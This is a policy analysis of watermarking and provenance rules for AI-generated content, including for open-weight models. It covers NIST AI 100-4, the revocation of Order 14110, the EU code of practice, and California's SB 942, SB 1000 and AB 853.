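A removable watermark can still help identify text from people who don't try to remove it. NIST expects provenance tracking to help most with less sophisticated users, who don't seek out unmarked tools or don't know how to remove a mark. A watermark embedded in the weights would extend this to text from people who run an open model at home. Their text would carry the mark by default, whatever software they used, and the mark would probably survive if they compressed the model to fit on a laptop. How useful this is depends on what share of open-model text comes from copies that nobody has fine-tuned, which these experiments did not measure.

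Having several texts from one source helps here too, even if the mark is badly weakened. Suppose fine-tuning has reduced detection to 30% per text, at a false positive rate of 1%. A platform checks ten posts from an account and acts only if the detector flags at least two. If the model wrote all ten, the platform will act about 85% of the time. If a person wrote them, it will act about 0.4% of the time. (The calculation assumes that errors on different posts are independent. One person's posts may share habits that confuse the detector, so the real rate of false accusations could be higher.)

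Public weights also help some detectors that don't rely on watermarks. NIST explains that some text detectors examine the probability that the model would have given to each word. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open model, while a closed service may not reveal them. A similar model can sometimes stand in when the original is closed or unknown. Publishing the weights would also remove one obstacle to checking images for tree-ring watermarks, although the checker might still need a secret key. The same access lets people tune a model to evade detectors, so it is hard to say whether public weights help detection or evasion more.

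Gloaguen and colleagues argue that a company running a closed service has reason to fear that someone will forge its mark on harmful text, whereas anyone can make an open model produce harmful text with a real mark. A mark from an open model is therefore little evidence of the developer's conduct, and forgery matters less in that respect. A false mark could still discredit something a person really wrote, which is NIST's other concern.

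The biggest limit on all of this may be that people can choose another model. In 2025 Gloaguen and colleagues judged that the latest open models, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, had come close to the best closed ones. They warned that if this trend continued, malicious users could avoid any watermarked service by using an open model. In 2026 Scharff and colleagues also described open models as nearly state of the art. Both teams mention this as background and did not measure the gap, and both were writing about language models, not image or voice models. For text, however, users may now lose little quality by switching to an open model to avoid a closed service's watermark.

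## What happened to the work after the order was revoked

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, two months after NIST published AI 100-4. NIST's web page about the order now contains little more than a notice that it was revoked. The report was still in NIST's publications catalogue in July 2026, with no sign in its record that it had been withdrawn or replaced.

When a president revokes an executive order, agencies no longer have to carry it out, but their existing publications remain in place unless someone withdraws them. AI 100-4 was also easy to keep in place because it is not binding on anyone.

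Three days later, Trump set up a process that could lead to such a decision. In Order 14179 of 23 January (Federal Register, 2025), he told three White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and identify anything that might conflict with a new policy of sustaining American "dominance" in AI. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as appropriate and where the law allowed. The order names two documents for revision, both OMB memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and doesn't mention NIST. The reviewers may have read AI 100-4 and seen no conflict, or they may never have got to it, and the catalogue record doesn't show which.

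NIST didn't need the order to work on synthetic content. Congress had already told the agency, in the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act of 2020, to support research on measurements and standards for tools that examine synthesised or manipulated content. That mandate is much narrower than section 4.5 of the order, since it doesn't lead to labels on content. The COPIED Act, which a group of senators reintroduced in April 2025, would give NIST a broader mandate to develop standards for watermarking, provenance and detection.

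### The unfinished steps of section 4.5

The order's deadlines show how far the work could have got before the revocation:

- Commerce completed its report to the White House, under 4.5(a), in June 2024.
- Commerce's guidance, under 4.5(b), was due by 23 December 2024. If Commerce meant AI 100-4 to serve as the guidance, it met the deadline. If it planned a separate document and had not issued it by 20 January, its duty to do so ended that day.
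- OMB's instructions to agencies on labelling their own content, under 4.5(c), were due 180 days after the guidance. That means 19 May 2025 if AI 100-4 counted as the guidance, or 21 June if Commerce issued something else on the last permitted day.
- The procurement council's review, under 4.5(d), had no date of its own and depended on the guidance.

So on either reading, the order was revoked months before OMB's deadline. OMB could have acted before the revocation, but the order didn't require it to act that early.

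### Narrower federal projects

In January 2025 the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada and Britain published guidance on Content Credentials (C2PA metadata). This guidance comes closer than any other later federal work to what OMB was supposed to do, but it doesn't require any agency to label its content.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department directed the center to focus on voluntary testing agreements with companies and on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

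Order 14179 had also called for an AI action plan within 180 days. In the plan, published in July 2025, the White House treated deepfakes mainly as a problem for the courts. It recommended that NIST consider turning an existing evaluation of deepfake detection, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. This is a sensible place to start, because a judge deciding whether to admit a recording needs to know the detection tool's error rates on that kind of recording.

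The Department of Homeland Security has been testing software that checks people's identity remotely. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the department was extending those tests to AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes. Government-run tests could supply the kind of measurements that NIST's review lacked, though a tool that catches a forged driving licence may be useless on a viral photograph.

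### The EU's marking duty and its code

Section 4.5 put no marking duty on private companies, but lawmakers in the EU and California have since done so.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, with allowance for cost and the state of the art. The transparency obligations apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

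The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from most of its rules, but not from Article 50.

The code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary guide to complying with the article. Independent experts wrote it and took comments on the second draft (European Commission, 2026) until 30 March. The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Unlike NIST's guidance, the code is tied to a binding law, which companies must follow even if they ignore the code.

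GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, says that a notice in an open model's documentation telling downstream users about best practices is enough to satisfy the code of practice. If so, much of the practical burden would fall on whoever builds a product from the model. But GitHub was using the comparison to argue for lighter rules in California, and its one-sentence summary may leave out conditions.

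The final version of AI 100-4 came too late to shape the two founding laws. NIST published it in November 2024, after the EU had adopted the AI Act in June and California had enacted its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in September. Later documents could have drawn on the report, but the chairs of the group that wrote the EU code's marking rules credited California's law, which they called "instrumental" in defining and negotiating those rules. Their statement appears in a press release from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). Becker wrote the California law, so his office had every reason to publicize the praise.

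That press release doesn't mention NIST, and neither does *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that later amended the law. The analysis's account of watermarks overlaps with NIST's, including on how easily people can remove or forge them, but researchers knew about these weaknesses well before 2024.

### California's rules for developers

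SB 942 took effect on 2 August 2026 (Becker's office gives the date as 1 August). Developers must put a machine-readable disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems produce. The disclosure must include the developer's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Text is exempt, so the law doesn't cover the text watermarks that researchers have tried to embed in open weights.

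Less than two months later, on 30 September, Governor Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote much of the act and took effect immediately. The changes to the act's licence terms matter most for open models. The table draws on the committee's analysis, TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, which describes the law as it stood in August, and Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), which describes the final version.

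| | SB 942 in August 2026 | SB 1000, June draft | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Any developer of a system publicly accessible in California | Same as the draft |
| Visible label | Developer must offer it as an option | No requirement | No requirement |
| Developer knows that a licensee's changes broke the rules | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Terminate the licence within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, terminate the licence or notify the licensee |
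| Licensee's duty | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using or sharing it, including copies | After a notice, fix it or stop within 96 hours, and report back |

Removing the user threshold could extend the act to hobbyists. Someone who adapts an open image generator and posts the result for anyone to download may now have the same basic duty as Google. In August, the act's penalty was $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation for a developer. If SB 1000 didn't change that, a month without the disclosure could in principle cost $150,000. But the new law does lower one compliance cost by letting developers send users to a suitable third-party checking tool instead of running their own.

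The visible label was dropped because, Becker argued, visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic even when it isn't. That reasoning is consistent with the user studies. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that a visible label is still the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from. The objection has some merit, since a hidden disclosure helps only people whose software reads it.

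SB 1000 also exempts "minor modifications" such as cropping and colour changes, which spares people who use AI to tidy up genuine photographs. WITNESS (2026) wanted a further rule for content that already carries a disclosure. A system making even a minor change would have to update the disclosure and keep a link to the original, where technically feasible. Without such a rule, a routine crop might break the provenance record.

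### The dispute over open-source licences

In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, a company that makes image generators, in opposing the draft's licence terms. Open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable, so that programmers can build on other people's work without fear of losing the right to use it. A developer who has released a model on those terms can't easily terminate one user's licence. The coalition argued that termination was also unnecessary, because the law already covers people who modify and deploy a system. It proposed a notice in the documentation instead, which it said the EU code allowed.

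Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, disagreed with the coalition. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) argued that widely used AI systems aren't free software anyway, and that the coalition had not named a single model whose distribution the law would prevent. Permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add further terms. Under the GPL, a stricter family of licences that requires people to share their changes on the same terms, anyone who can't satisfy both the licence and an outside obligation already has to stop distributing the software.

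Kühn's challenge to name an affected model is fair, and the coalition should have met it. One candidate is FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator whose weights Black Forest Labs released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Adding terms to a future release would not change the terms on copies people already hold. The GPL argument shows only that the licence and the law are compatible in theory. If obeying both means that everyone has to stop distributing the model, the result is still what the coalition warned about.

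The blog post *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, written in August about a later draft, takes a position between the two. The duty to terminate applied only if a developer knew that an "identifiable" licensee had broken the rules, and the draft said developers needn't monitor anyone. The duty would rarely affect a developer who simply posts weights online. The post still objects to the ban on further sharing, because a developer can't practically recall copies that have been passed on many times.

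The enacted version gives the coalition much of what it wanted. A developer can now send a notice and leave the licence in place. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it has neither fixed the system nor stopped using it, the developer must tell the state's Attorney General. Enforcement no longer depends on revoking an irrevocable licence. The rule is still stricter than requiring a line in the documentation. Many people publish modified models under named accounts, so a complaint about one of them could start the developer's 72 hours.

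TechNet, a technology industry group, had complained that the bill made model developers police their customers. The final act keeps some of that burden but doesn't require developers to look for violations.

### What is technically feasible with open weights

SB 1000 requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". C2PA metadata alone doesn't fit that description, because people can delete it. TechInformed explains that C2PA addresses this with a watermark or a digital fingerprint of the content, either of which lets a checker find a copy of the lost metadata stored elsewhere. But users of an open image generator may be able to leave out the watermark too.

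The law also limits the duty to what is technically feasible. The most natural reading seems to be that the developer has to do what is feasible, such as supplying marking software that is on by default, and isn't responsible when a user disables it. The licence rules fit this reading, since they deal separately with licensees who modify a system. The August blog post gave two other readings: either the limit excuses open models from the permanence requirement, or publishing their weights is illegal in California. Courts haven't had long to consider the law, which is two months old.

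On that reading, the duty would expand as the technology improved. If researchers found a way to build a lasting watermark into an image model's weights, a developer might have to use it. The results for text watermarks suggest that researchers are not close to finding one.

California legislation that Newsom signed on 30 September also bans deleting a digital watermark, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The ban may deter companies and ordinary users, but probably not someone making fraudulent images at home, who is already breaking more serious laws.

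### Sites that host models

In October 2025 California enacted AB 853, which extends the act to online platforms and device makers. From 1 January 2027 large platforms must let users inspect provenance information, and from 2028 makers of cameras and other recording devices will have duties too. The platform rule addresses the audits' finding that provenance signals were being ignored or stripped.

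Also from 1 January 2027, websites must not knowingly offer the source code or weights of a generative AI system for download, whether free or paid, if the system doesn't place the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). The rule applies to sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and could also apply to a university's download page.

A practical reason to regulate hosts is that a large hosting site is easy to find and can take a model down, while California would struggle to fine an anonymous developer abroad. The Assembly committee's analysis also describes how people have exploited open-source models to make sexual deepfakes cheaper and more accessible.

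The August blog post argued that the rule becomes far broader once SB 1000 removes the user threshold. Any image, video or audio model could then be a problem for a host, instead of mainly those from perhaps a dozen large companies. The post predicted that hosts' lawyers would respond with automatic filters, blocks on Californian users, or a requirement that uploaders vouch for their models. These predictions are about a draft and assume that the final act left the hosting rule unchanged.

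It is also unclear what a host would check, because separate software usually does the marking. The same weights might comply when run in one program and fail in another. A host could check whether the uploader supplied marking software, but it couldn't tell from the download how people would later use the model.
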